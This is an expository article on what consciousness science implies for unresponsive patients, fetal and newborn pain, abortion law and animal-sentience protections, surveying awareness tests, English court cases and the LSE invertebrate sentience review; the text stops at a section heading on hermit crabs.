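# Consequences of consciousness science for medicine, animal welfare and legal responsibility

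## What the 2025 review claims and how consciousness is tested

Consciousness, or awareness, means having experience of any kind, such as tasting coffee, feeling a toothache or dreaming. It is absent in deep, dreamless sleep. Neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers want to know which brain processes accompany experience and which creatures have it. The modern search began around 1990, when Francis Crick and Christof Koch called for renewed work on these processes, known as the "neural correlates of consciousness". Researchers still do not agree on a theory.

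Axel Cleeremans, Liad Mudrik and Anil Seth surveyed the field in *Consciousness science*, a review published in *Frontiers in Science* in October 2025 that closes with a part headed "What if we succeed?". They argue that an explanation of consciousness would change medicine, the treatment of animals and the law, and that many of these changes may come with a partial explanation, well before a complete one. They decline to predict when either explanation will come.

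Most of the practical consequences of consciousness science depend on a test for consciousness, a measurement that would let us judge whether a person, animal or system is conscious when it cannot tell us. Doctors could use a test on patients who do not respond and perhaps, more controversially, on fetuses. Lawmakers could use one to decide which animals to protect. A test matters less in criminal law, because a defendant can usually talk. There, Cleeremans and colleagues expect the courts to be unsettled by a better account of how the brain produces voluntary action and how far conscious intention controls it.

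### What a test could be testing for

People use the word "consciousness" for several things, and Cleeremans and colleagues separate them with three distinctions.

The first distinction is between level and contents. Level concerns whether a creature is conscious at all, as it is when awake but not in a coma. Contents are what it is conscious of, such as a red chair, a smell or a worry. A test can show that somebody is conscious without showing what the experience is like.

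Perceptual awareness is experience of the world and of one's own body, while self-awareness is the experience of being a self, which ranges from simple moods to thinking of oneself as "I". The reviewers suppose few people doubt that dogs consciously see and smell, but they find no convincing evidence that dogs reflect on themselves. They also warn against treating sensitivity alone as perception. A Venus flytrap and a phone camera both react to their surroundings, but there is little reason to think either experiences anything.

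The last distinction is between what consciousness feels like, which the philosopher Ned Block called phenomenal consciousness, and what it does, which he called access consciousness. The bittersweet taste of a cocktail is an example of phenomenal consciousness, while being able to report the taste, reason about it and order another is access consciousness. Every test must infer the feeling from something measurable, such as a response or a pattern of brain activity, and most disputes about tests begin with that inference.

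Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. It is narrower than consciousness, since a creature that saw colours but never enjoyed or minded anything would be conscious but not sentient. The distinction matters for animals because many philosophers tie moral status to sentience in particular, and neither of the two tests below measures sentience.

### Following commands without moving

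Doctors usually test for awareness after a brain injury by asking the patient to do something, but paralysis can prevent an aware patient from responding. In 2006, in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, Adrian Owen and colleagues looked for brain activity that would show a patient was following instructions. Their patient was a 23-year-old woman, five months after a road accident, whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative, meaning that she was awake at times but showed no behaviour that suggested awareness.

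She lay in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks blood flow as a sign of local brain activity. The researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her house, with periods of rest in between. During the tennis instruction, activity rose in the supplementary motor area, which is involved in planning movement. During the house instruction, it rose in regions that deal with places and routes. Healthy volunteers who followed the same instructions showed the same patterns.

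The word "tennis" might set off brain activity by itself, without the patient deciding to imagine anything. Comparison with rest does not rule this out, because the two instructions used different words. Owen's group gave two arguments against this explanation. First, the patient's activity lasted the full thirty seconds, until the instruction to rest, whereas an automatic reaction to a word should fade quickly. Second, the relevant regions showed no sustained activity when healthy volunteers heard a sentence with the same key word but no instruction, such as a statement that a man enjoyed playing tennis. This is a good control, but it comes from healthy brains, and an injured brain might react to words differently.

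Even if the patient was following the command, a further argument is needed to show that this is evidence of awareness. Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) call the usual argument "redeployment" in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*. According to this argument, doctors already accept squeezing a hand on command as evidence of awareness, so they should also accept command following that shows only in a scan. The argument is persuasive for brain-injured adults, but it assumes that the bedside criterion is valid, and it does not apply to other populations. For example, Bayne and colleagues think it implausible to count command following as reliable evidence of consciousness in an AI system.

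### Measuring the complexity of the brain's response

Command following requires hearing, language, memory and the will to cooperate. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) doesn't depend on these because it measures how the brain responds to a small jolt.

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses a coil held against the scalp to stimulate the brain. A current of about 5,000 amperes runs through the coil for a few hundred microseconds, and the resulting magnetic field passes through the skull and induces an electric field in the cortex below (Ziemann, Bai and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*). Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical response millisecond by millisecond, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). Researchers repeat the pulse, typically more than a hundred times, and average the recordings.

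Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, turned such recordings into a number. They estimated which parts of the cortex responded significantly, and when, during the first 300 milliseconds. They put the results in a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment, entering 1 for a significant response and 0 for none. Then they ran a compression algorithm on the table, similar to those that shrink computer files, and corrected the result for the proportion of ones and zeros.

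Two strings of sixteen digits show what the compression measures:

- 0101010101010101
- 0110100011101001

The algorithm reads from left to right and cuts off a piece each time it reaches a run of digits that has not occurred before. The first string gives three pieces: 0, 1, and the rest, which repeats the opening pair. The second gives six: 0, 1, 10, 100, 0111 and 01001. Both strings have eight zeros and eight ones, but the second takes more information to write down.

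A brain response is easy to compress if the pulse activates only a small patch of cortex, which leaves the table nearly all zeros, or if it sets off the same slow wave everywhere, which fills the table with repetition. Casali and colleagues saw both in one sleeping volunteer. In dreamless sleep, a moderate pulse produced a brief local response and a PCI of 0.21, while a stronger one spread across the cortex and still scored only 0.23. The same person scored 0.51 awake. The index is high only when many regions respond in different ways. It ranged from 0.44 to 0.67 across 32 healthy people who were awake, and from 0.12 to 0.31 in dreamless sleep or under one of three anaesthetics.

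The published cut-off is 0.31, and higher values are taken to indicate consciousness. It comes from *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016), which studied 150 people, some healthy and some brain-injured but able to communicate, who could all report whether they had been conscious. The sample included people who were conscious but disconnected from their surroundings. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) identifies these states as dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia. The cut-off sorted every case correctly, but this slightly overstates its accuracy because the researchers chose it to separate these same people.

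A fairer test of the cut-off used patients whose data had not helped set it. The 2016 team found high values in 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients, who show slight but definite signs of awareness, and in 9 of 43 vegetative patients. In Moscow, Sinitsyn and colleagues applied the same cut-off and found high values in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 vegetative ones. So the test rarely misses patients whose awareness doctors can already see. The high values in 13 vegetative patients are harder to interpret. These patients may have been aware, or the index may sometimes be high without awareness, and a bedside diagnosis cannot settle which. Sinitsyn and colleagues had six-month outcomes for three of their four. One progressed to a minimally conscious state and two did not improve.

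### How much a pass or a fail should change one's mind

Command-following tests have also been compared with bedside diagnosis, in a much larger sample and with far less reassuring results. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, pooled data on 353 adults from six centres in several countries. All had, or were emerging from, a disorder of consciousness (coma, the vegetative state or the minimally conscious state). Staff first examined each patient at the bedside with a standard scale. The patients then received commands, such as to imagine playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, during fMRI, EEG or both.

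Of 241 patients with no observable response to commands, 60 (25%) showed a response in their brain activity. This combination is called cognitive motor dissociation. Twenty-eight of the 60 were among the 140 patients whom the bedside examination had classed as comatose or vegetative. The other 32 had already shown other signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes, so for them the finding did not overturn a diagnosis of unconsciousness.

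The most informative result about the test comes from the other 112 patients, who responded to commands at the bedside or could speak intelligibly. Only 43 of them (38%) passed. The scanner and the electrodes missed the other 69, whose ability was obvious at the bedside. Bodien and colleagues offer several reasons. The brain tasks require minutes of sustained attention and memory, while a bedside command takes seconds. The statistical thresholds are strict to avoid false alarms. Patients' responsiveness also fluctuates, and a session may take place when it is low.

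The methods do not yet appear to be interchangeable. The share of unresponsive patients who passed ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another, though the centres also recruited different patients and used different tasks. fMRI and EEG results agreed little more than chance would predict, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.04, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Patients who had both tests passed at least one of them more often (36 of 79) than those who had only fMRI (11 of 61) or only EEG (13 of 101). A second test makes it more likely that an aware patient will be detected, but also that a patient will pass by chance.

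The table shows what a family or a doctor might conclude from one test result. It covers 200 hypothetical unresponsive patients, each as likely to be aware as not before the test. It uses 38% as the test's sensitivity, the share of aware patients who pass. The false-positive rate, the share of unaware patients who pass, has to be assumed because nobody knows independently which unresponsive patients are unaware, and the table uses 5%.

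| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 38 | 62 | 100 |
| Not aware | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| All | 43 | 157 | 200 |

Of the 43 who pass, 38 are aware, so a pass raises the probability of awareness from 50% to about 88%. Of the 157 who fail, 62 are aware, so a fail lowers it only to about 40% and is weak evidence of unawareness. The result for a pass depends heavily on the assumed false-positive rate. If that rate were 15%, a pass would raise the probability only to about 72%, while the figure for a fail would barely change, to 42%.

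The 38% figure is uncertain for unresponsive patients because it comes from patients who had shown that they could hear and understand an instruction. An unresponsive patient may be aware but have lost language, and would then fail every time. Including such patients would lower the test's sensitivity and make a fail even weaker evidence that a patient is unaware. Sensitivity could also be higher than 38% among patients whose injury destroyed only movement and spared thought. Bayne and colleagues recommend this sort of Bayesian reasoning, in which a result updates a stated prior probability, when a patient passes one test and fails another. Well-founded priors are hard to find, as they concede, but this approach makes people state the ones they use.

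### Beyond adults who can report

Researchers set the PCI cut-off using people who could wake up and describe what they had experienced. Fetuses, newborns and octopuses cannot give such reports. Bayne and colleagues argue that there is no independent way to check who in such a population is conscious, and that if there were, the test would be unnecessary. Error rates also do not carry over from one population to another, because a sign that is reliable in adults may be a poor indicator of consciousness in a creature with a different brain.

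A theory of consciousness might fill the gap by specifying what to look for in any system, but the theories differ greatly on this. Integrated information theory starts from the observation that each experience is specific and unified, and identifies consciousness with a physical property, Φ (phi), that measures how far a system's parts form an irreducible whole. Cleeremans and colleagues note that, on this view, consciousness is probably widespread among living things and may extend to some complex non-living systems. The theory inspired PCI, but PCI does not measure Φ, and its success is also consistent with rival theories.

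Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only when another state in the same mind represents it. For a person to see red consciously, the visual system must register red and another mental state must represent that the person is seeing it. Only creatures that can monitor their own mental states, at least implicitly, might then be conscious. A bee could count as conscious under the first theory but not under a higher-order theory, even if researchers agreed on every fact about its behaviour.

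Experiments have not settled which theory of consciousness is right. A database that Cleeremans and colleagues describe held 511 experiments by mid-2025. Researchers had interpreted 125 of them as supporting integrated information theory and 10 as challenging it, compared with 14 and 9 for higher-order theories. These counts are not a reliable way to rank the theories, because results tend to favour whichever theory the experimenters had in mind, and an earlier analysis of the database found that only 7% of experiments set out to test more than one. Testing the theories on fetuses or bees is also circular, since checking what a theory predicts about them requires a test of consciousness that already works on them.

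Bayne and colleagues propose extending tests of consciousness to new groups in stages. Researchers begin with adults who can report their experiences and keep the tests that agree with those reports and with one another. They then try those tests on a neighbouring group, such as sedated adults, brain-injured patients or infants, and add new ones that suit it. They gain confidence in independent tests that agree and lose confidence in any that repeatedly disagree with the rest, and they apply what they learn to the original group as well. They then take the revised set of tests to a group further removed from the first. The approach follows the history of the thermometer, which people first trusted because it agreed with their sense of hot and cold and later used to correct that sense. It assumes that consciousness, like heat, has a single underlying nature on which the tests can converge.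 If the word covers several loosely related things, the tests may never converge.

The plan also needs an order for testing groups beyond human adults, because the results from each group determine how confidently researchers apply a test to the next. By some measures a newborn is closer to a human adult than an octopus is, but by others, such as cognitive ability, the octopus might be closer. In *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, Brown, Paul and Birch argued for starting with animals. Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) replied in *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy* that they were unsure how much the two sides disagreed.

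## Medical decisions about unresponsive patients, fetuses and newborns

When an unresponsive patient passes a test for awareness, the family will want to know whether the patient will recover and whether there is now a way to talk to them. A positive test helps answer both questions, though less than one might hope. The doctors may also have to decide whether to keep the patient alive, and a positive test can be a reason to do so or a reason not to.

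### Recovery after a positive test

Much of the evidence on recovery comes from Jan Claassen's group at Columbia University. In *Detection of Brain Activation in Unresponsive Patients with Acute Brain Injury* (2019), the group used EEG to test 104 intensive-care patients who did not respond to commands, typically about four days after injury. Sixteen showed cognitive motor dissociation. A year later, 7 of the 16 (44%) could manage on their own for at least eight hours a day, compared with 12 of 84 (14%) without it. In a larger 2022 study by the same group, the figures were 41% and 10%. McDonough (2026), in *The Covert Consciousness Dilemma*, attributes these later figures to the 2019 study. Covert awareness was the strongest predictor of recovery in the larger study, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Hidden Consciousness Detected with EEG Predicts Recovery of Unresponsive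 Patients*.

These differences are large, but more than half of the patients who passed the test did not regain independence within the year. Of the 19 patients in the 2019 study who did regain it, 12 had failed the test, so failing is a poor reason to give up on a patient.

Decisions to stop treatment may also distort the recovery figures. McDonough cites research in which 70% of intensive-care deaths from traumatic brain injury followed the withdrawal of life support, often within three days. A patient who dies this way counts as not having recovered, though nobody knows whether they would have recovered with continued treatment. Some other studies have found no link between covert awareness and prognosis. The encouraging results come from recently injured patients, so it would be a mistake to apply them to patients who have been unresponsive for years.

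### From steering a tone to answering a question

In October 2026 Claassen's group reported in the journal *Brain* that some unresponsive patients could control a computer. The group tested 41 patients within days of a severe brain injury. The patients wore ordinary EEG electrodes and heard a beeping tone through headphones. A recorded voice asked them to change the tone by trying to open and close a hand, and a program converted their brain activity into changes in the sound as they tried. *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026) reports that about one in three succeeded, including every patient in whom a separate examination had found cognitive motor dissociation. *Jeder Dritte im scheinbaren Koma steuert einen Computer mit Gedanken* (Lenz, 2026) gives the exact number as 13 and adds that these patients later regained consciousness and independence markedly more often than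 the rest. The study was small and took place at a single hospital, and nobody has yet held a conversation through the system.

Answering a question demands more than steering a tone, because the patient must produce one of two signals reliably and on purpose. A few patients have done this during fMRI, for example by imagining tennis for "yes" and walking around the house for "no". Kazazian and Owen (2025), in *Consciousness science at a crossroads*, an editorial on the Cleeremans review, report that some long-term patients have described their memories, emotions and pain in this way, and hope that patients might one day contribute to decisions about their own care.

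Under English law, a person making a treatment decision must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. A "yes" to "Do you want to live?" would not show that the patient understood the prognosis. Saying whether something hurts demands far less of the patient, and staff could act on the answer at once. Claassen has said the system should eventually let patients report pain and hunger.

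### The British dispute over scans

The Royal College of Physicians does not include brain scans in the routine diagnosis of patients with prolonged disorders of consciousness. In the Court of Appeal ruling *PC, Re*, King (2024) quotes the rule in the College's 2020 guideline that an investigation is appropriate only if its result will alter clinical management and it is in the patient's best interests. Diagnosis is based mainly on observation by experienced staff and repeated use of standard behavioural scales.

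In *Prolonged disorders of consciousness* (2021), Neil Scolding, Adrian Owen and John Keown objected mainly that the guideline sets aside the tests that can detect awareness when behaviour shows none, although a substantial minority of unresponsive patients pass them. They also pointed out that guidelines elsewhere are more receptive to such tests. The European Academy of Neurology's guideline, also from 2020, recommends considering them where they are available.

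Derick Wade, who co-chaired the group that wrote the British guideline, replied with several colleagues in 2022. They argued that the tests are still research tools and that nobody has shown that they add actionable information to what doctors learn from prolonged expert observation. This argument has some merit, especially late after an injury. If years of observation have lowered the probability that a patient is aware to 5%, passing a test would raise it only to about 29%, given the error rates assumed in the previous section's table.

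The rule that a scan must be able to alter management is not entirely neutral, because no scan can meet it if doctors would recommend stopping treatment whether or not the patient had some awareness. In *The Hillingdon Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v YD & Others* (Theis, 2025), the treating consultant accepted that his patient might come to show minimally conscious behaviour, but said this would not change the recommendation to stop tube feeding. The dispute is therefore partly about how accurate scans are and partly about whether awareness matters to the decision. The guideline was still the working standard when the court ruled in August 2025.

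### "Aware, therefore keep alive"

It is natural to think that discovering awareness settles the matter in favour of treatment. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The patient is aware.
2. If a patient is aware, continued life is good for that patient.
3. If continued life is good for a patient, doctors should provide the treatment that sustains it.

A test is relevant only to premise 1. Premise 3 has well-known exceptions. A competent adult may refuse treatment that would benefit them, and in England a valid refusal made in advance binds doctors.

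In *Brain Damage and the Moral Significance of Consciousness* (2009), Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu argue against premise 2. A patient who is aware but paralysed, isolated and possibly in pain can suffer, perhaps for years, whereas a patient with no experience cannot. Awareness may therefore strengthen the case for letting the patient die. Kahane and Savulescu also doubt that experience alone gives someone an interest in continuing to live, as opposed to an interest in not suffering. An interest in continuing to live may require more, such as hopes or plans for one's own future.

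Mackenzie Graham replied in *A Fate Worse Than Death?* (2017) that the main theories of well-being do not clearly imply that these patients would be better off dead. The nearest evidence comes from people with locked-in syndrome, who are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed. In *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome patients*, Bruno and colleagues (2011) found that 47 of 65 described themselves as happy. Healthy people tend to assume such patients are much less happy than this. But all 65 could communicate, which may be the main thing that makes such a life bearable, and only about half of those invited replied. The survey shows that a paralysed life need not be miserable, but we cannot infer from it how any particular patient who is unable to communicate is faring.

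### Two English rulings

English courts ask whether treatment is in the patient's best interests. They consider the patient's past wishes, beliefs and values as well as medical facts. Two recent cases about tube feeding had outcomes that one would not expect from the argument above.

YD, a 60-year-old man, had a brain haemorrhage in October 2024. After 13 structured assessments, his doctors diagnosed a vegetative state with no prospect of recovery, and the hospital asked the court for permission to stop feeding him. His two partners disagreed because they had seen him squeeze a hand and follow objects with his eyes. The doctors put these movements down to reflexes. The judge, Theis, accepted the diagnosis but ordered feeding to continue. YD had believed for decades that mind and spirit can heal the body, and the judge concluded that he would have seen the small changes as signs of progress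 and wanted to go on. The evidence for his beliefs was unusually good, because the partners had not known about each other until he fell ill, and they described him in the same way.

PC was 31 when her heart stopped in July 2020. Her doctors placed her at the bottom of the minimally conscious range, so on paper she was more aware than YD. She cried, moaned and grimaced, and nobody, including her family, had seen a sign of pleasure. The trial judge authorised withdrawal of feeding, against her mother's wishes, and King, with two other appeal judges, refused permission to appeal. The trial judge had found no conclusive evidence of what PC would have wanted, and so relied mainly on the burdens of her condition. (He also declared himself satisfied that she would not wish to continue, which is hard to square with that finding.)

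PC's slight awareness did not count in favour of keeping her alive, and if anything it counted against doing so, because it made it more likely that she felt the distress. In YD's case, his values were decisive in favour of keeping him alive, even though the court thought his awareness was extremely limited, if he had any. Besides having different values, YD showed much less sign of distress than PC.

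Neither court had a scan to consider. The lawyer for PC's mother raised covert consciousness as a ground of appeal, but had not suggested that anyone could or should scan PC. King held that the trial judge had no need to address the issue. Kazazian and Owen expect validated tests to give courts more objective evidence. Judging by these two rulings, such evidence would be most useful if it showed what a patient feels or wants, rather than only changing the patient's diagnosis.

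### Nociception and felt pain before birth

A fetus has no past values to consult and cannot follow commands, so the debate about fetal awareness has started from anatomy and centred on pain. Nociception, the nervous system's detection of damaging stimuli, can occur without felt pain. A spinal reflex can pull a limb away from a needle without involving the cortex.

Fetuses can also release stress hormones in response to injury. In *Fetal plasma cortisol and β-endorphin response to intrauterine needling*, Giannakoulopoulos and colleagues (1994) studied fetuses from about 20 weeks that needed blood sampling or transfusion. Hormone levels rose when the needle went through the fetus's abdomen but not when it entered the umbilical cord, which has no pain nerves. The fetus's body evidently registered the injury, but structures below the cortex can drive this hormonal response, so it does not show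 that the fetus felt anything.

The most widely held view is that feeling pain requires signals to reach the cortex through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists concluded in *Fetal Awareness* (2022) that a fetus lacks these connections before about 24 weeks of pregnancy, counted from the last menstrual period, and is unlikely to feel pain before 28 weeks.

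In *Reconsidering fetal pain* (2020), Stuart Derbyshire and John Bockmann conclude that neuroscience cannot rule out a raw form of pain, without any thought of oneself as suffering, before 24 weeks. Derbyshire had earlier argued against fetal pain, and the two hold opposing views on abortion. They point out that fibres from the thalamus reach the subplate, a temporary layer beneath the developing cortex, as early as 12 weeks and may already be working there. They also cite adults who still feel pain after extensive damage to the cortical areas usually associated with it. The evidence supports no stronger claim, because those adults had lost only parts of a mature cortex, and nobody has shown that activity in the subplate produces experience.

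Others think consciousness begins much later. Mellor and colleagues (2005) argued in *The importance of 'awareness' for understanding fetal pain* that low oxygen, warmth and sedating chemicals in the womb keep the fetus in a sleep-like state until birth. However, much of their evidence comes from sheep, and sleep does not prevent pain in adults, who wake up when something hurts enough. Some theories that tie consciousness to monitoring one's own mental states would put its beginning even later, possibly after the first birthday.

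### Recordings from fetuses and newborns

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) can measure a fetus's brain activity through the mother's abdomen by detecting the weak magnetic fields that the activity produces. In *Magnetoencephalographic signatures of conscious processing before birth*, Moser and colleagues (2021) used MEG to record the responses of 56 fetuses, aged 25 to 40 weeks, to sequences of four tones. In some blocks, the usual sequence was three identical tones followed by a different one, but an occasional sequence had four identical tones. A brain can detect this change only if it has learned the pattern across sequences, because no single tone in the unusual sequence stands out. Adults usually respond to the change only when they have consciously noticed the rule. The fetuses responded to it reliably only after 35 weeks.

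This response may not always indicate awareness. Tzovara and colleagues (2015), in *Neural detection of complex sound sequences in the absence of consciousness*, found a similar response in some comatose patients. Either those patients were covertly aware or the response does not require awareness, so the fetal result is ambiguous too.

Frohlich and colleagues (2024), in *Sex differences in prenatal development of neural complexity in the human brain*, measured the complexity of MEG responses to tones in fetuses and newborns. Complexity fell with age, and faster in boys. One might expect it to rise as awareness develops, because it tends to be higher in conscious adults than in unconscious ones. The fall may reflect a maturing brain responding to tones in a more orderly way. Whatever the explanation, the adult rule that more complexity means more consciousness cannot be applied to fetuses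 unchanged.

Tim Bayne, Joel Frohlich and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Consciousness in the cradle* that consciousness is probably present at birth or soon after, and perhaps in late pregnancy. They drew on several markers, including communication between large brain networks, attention, the combining of information from different senses, and responses to surprising sounds. Agreement among several markers is better evidence than a single marker, but researchers validated all of these on older people, and some have clear support only in babies several months old.

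Newborns offer more direct evidence on pain. *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain* (Goksan et al., 2015) found that lightly pricking the feet of ten babies activated 18 of the 20 brain regions that responded in adults. Jones and colleagues (2025) compared connectivity in pain-related brain networks across more than 300 newborns, many of them premature. The network for locating and gauging a stimulus reached adult-like connectivity at around 34 to 36 weeks after the mother's last period, and the emotional network at around 36 to 38 weeks. The network for appraising pain was still immature beyond full term. The babies were at rest, so the study did not measure their responses to pain. If its findings are roughly right, a very premature baby may register a heel prick without minding it as an adult would, but doctors could hardly rely on that when deciding whether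 to offer pain relief.

### Pain relief for newborns and fetuses

Until the 1980s, surgeons commonly operated on newborns, especially premature ones, using a drug to stop them moving and little or no anaesthetic. Many doctors believed that newborns could not feel pain or would not remember it. They also feared, with some reason at the time, that anaesthetics would kill the babies.

A publicised death and a clinical trial ended the practice. In 1985 Jeffrey Lawson, a premature baby in Washington, had heart surgery with a paralysing drug and no pain relief, and died some weeks later. His mother, Jill Lawson, found out afterwards and made the case public. *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green, 1987) then compared babies who received nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant with babies who also received fentanyl, a strong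 opioid. Those without fentanyl had much larger stress responses and more complications. The American Academy of Pediatrics called for anaesthesia in newborn surgery the same year.

The trial showed that treating newborns as though they could feel pain was safe and left them healthier. This was enough to change practice, even though the trial did not prove that newborns are conscious.

The same reasoning now applies to surgery on fetuses, such as repairing spina bifida in the womb before 26 weeks. The Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine advised in 2021 that fetuses should receive opioids during invasive operations, because the drugs reduce movement and harmful stress responses. A surgeon can follow this advice without taking a position on when fetuses begin to feel pain.

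### Fetal pain and abortion law

In 2010 Nebraska became the first US state to ban most abortions on the ground that a fetus can feel pain. Its law applies from 20 weeks after fertilisation, or 22 weeks by the usual medical count. That is about two weeks before the fetus develops the connections that the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists considers necessary for pain. Other states followed. In 2016 Utah instead required doctors to give the fetus pain relief in abortions from 20 weeks. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which ended the constitutional right to abortion, the Supreme Court listed "the mitigation of fetal pain" among the interests a state may pursue. Many states have since banned abortion much earlier in pregnancy, on grounds unrelated to pain.

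Evidence of awareness bears most directly on pain relief. If a fetus may be able to suffer, that is a reason to anaesthetise it, which could prevent the suffering. Justifying a ban on abortion takes a further argument, because the objection from pain would not apply to a painless abortion. Decisions about pain relief also have to take account of the pregnant woman, because drugs that reach the fetus through her bloodstream carry risks for her. Doctors in Utah complained that the law did not make clear what they were supposed to give.

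Many opponents of abortion would agree that pain is not the main issue. Some hold that a human being has a right to life from conception, whether or not it is aware of anything. Don Marquis argued in *Why Abortion Is Immoral* (1989) that killing is wrong because it deprives the victim of a valuable future, and that a fetus has such a future even if it feels nothing. On these views, proof that awareness begins at 35 weeks would not make an abortion at 12 weeks any more acceptable.

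Defenders of abortion rights can also be unmoved by evidence that fetuses are aware. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *A Defense of Abortion* (1971) that even a person with a full right to life has no right to use someone else's body without her consent. Her argument doesn't depend on when awareness begins, and neither do her opponents' replies that parents owe their children more than strangers owe each other, or that most pregnancies result from a voluntary act.

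On a third view, which L. W. Sumner defended in *Abortion and Moral Theory* (1981), a fetus gains moral standing when it becomes sentient, so early abortion is a private choice and late abortion needs a serious reason. Moving the estimated onset of sentience from 28 weeks to 12 would therefore change a good deal, but moving it from birth to 35 weeks would affect very few decisions. Only about 1% of abortions in the United States take place at 21 weeks or later.

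## Animal sentience and the laws that protect it

Much of the case for protecting animals rests on sentientism, which Cleeremans and colleagues define in *Consciousness science* as the view that moral status follows from the capacity for experience. Some sentientists think moral status requires sentience in particular, not just any kind of experience. On either view, boiling a lobster alive wrongs it only if it can experience something.

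Cleeremans and colleagues predict that an agreed theory of consciousness would make the line between conscious and non-conscious animals clearer. This could change how people regard the animals they eat, wear and experiment on. But the line could also become less important, as the line between living and non-living things did. Vitalists thought a special force separated the two, but biologists explained life without it, and Western doctors came to treat brain death as the end of the duty to keep a patient on life support. A successful theory of consciousness might likewise replace the question of which animals are conscious with questions nobody has thought to ask yet.

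There is no agreed theory yet, and people have to decide how to treat animals in the meantime.

### The New York Declaration

On 19 April 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers announced the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness at a conference at New York University. Nearly 600 academics have signed it, according to Walter Veit's *Breaking News* (2026). The Declaration is very short and amounts to an argument in three steps:

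1. There is strong scientific support for attributing conscious experience to mammals and birds.
2. There is at least a realistic possibility of conscious experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects.
3. When there is a realistic possibility that an animal is conscious, it is irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions affecting the animal.

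The first two steps are empirical, but the third is an ethical claim that no experiment could establish. Someone could accept that shrimps may well be conscious and still deny owing them anything. The third step is also fairly undemanding, since a person can take a risk to an animal seriously and still conclude that something else matters more. "Realistic possibility" has no stated probability, so one signatory could take it to mean 5% and another 50%.

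Some critics, including Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, think the Declaration overstates the science. One reason is that humans do a great deal without awareness. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can point accurately at objects they say they cannot see, a condition called blindsight. An experiment showing that an animal perceives, learns or decides is therefore weak evidence of consciousness unless it also rules out unconscious processing, and few animal experiments do.

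Three of the Declaration's organisers, the philosophers Kristin Andrews, Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo, defended the field's methods in *Evaluating animal consciousness* (2025). Researchers identify features that accompany an experience such as pain in humans, look for the same features in other animals, and adjust their confidence that those animals have the experience. This approach can support a probability but not prove it. It does not fully answer the critics, because a feature that often occurs without experience in humans should not raise anyone's confidence by much. That objection is stronger against the claim that insects are conscious than against the claim that they might be.

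Hanoch Ben-Yami, a philosopher in Vienna, rejected the New York Declaration two days after its launch. In *The Vienna Declaration on The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024), he argued that the signatories had inherited a confused concept from Descartes, who placed colours and sounds inside the mind. Without that concept, he thinks, the only coherent claim left is that animals have sensations and can see and hear, which he considers obvious and already a reason to treat them humanely. This may be a fair point about dogs, but it is less helpful for shrimp or fly larvae, because people disagree about whether they have sensations at all.

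### Eight criteria for sentience

The British government needed an answer for two groups of invertebrates. One was the cephalopods, which include octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. The other was the decapods, an order of about 15,000 species that includes crabs, lobsters and shrimps. It commissioned a team at the London School of Economics, and Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, assessed more than 300 studies against eight criteria:

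1. The animal has nociceptors, which are receptors for damaging stimuli.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or the animal's own brain chemicals change its response to damaging stimuli in the way one would expect if they reduced pain.
5. It trades off avoiding harm against gaining a reward, flexibly enough to suggest that its brain weighs the two on a common scale.
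6. It protects an injury flexibly, for example by tending or guarding the wound.
7. It learns to associate harm with a neutral signal, or learns new ways to avoid harm.
8. When injured, it values a painkiller, for example by choosing a place where it can get one.

The team built on an influential 1991 list but made its behavioural criteria stricter. The old list counted any protective response similar to a human's, so a reflex involving only nociception could qualify.

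For each group of animals, the team stated its confidence that the animals met each criterion. "High" confidence meant that the team found the evidence convincing, though some reasonable doubt remained. The team counted high or very high confidence on seven criteria as very strong evidence of sentience, on five as strong evidence, and on three as substantial evidence.

| Animals | Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Evidence of sentience |
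|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 5 | Strong |
| Squid and cuttlefish | 4 | Substantial |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 3 | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 3 | Substantial |
| Caridean shrimps | 2 | Below the lowest grade |
| Penaeid shrimps | 1 | Below the lowest grade |

The low scores mostly reflect a lack of research. Few people have studied pain in penaeid shrimps, the family that includes most farmed prawns. The team was not highly confident that any of the animals failed any criterion. It recommended protecting all cephalopods and decapods, including the shrimps, reasoning that the law already protects every vertebrate based on studies of a few species, such as laboratory rats.

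### What a hermit crab gives up to avoid a shock

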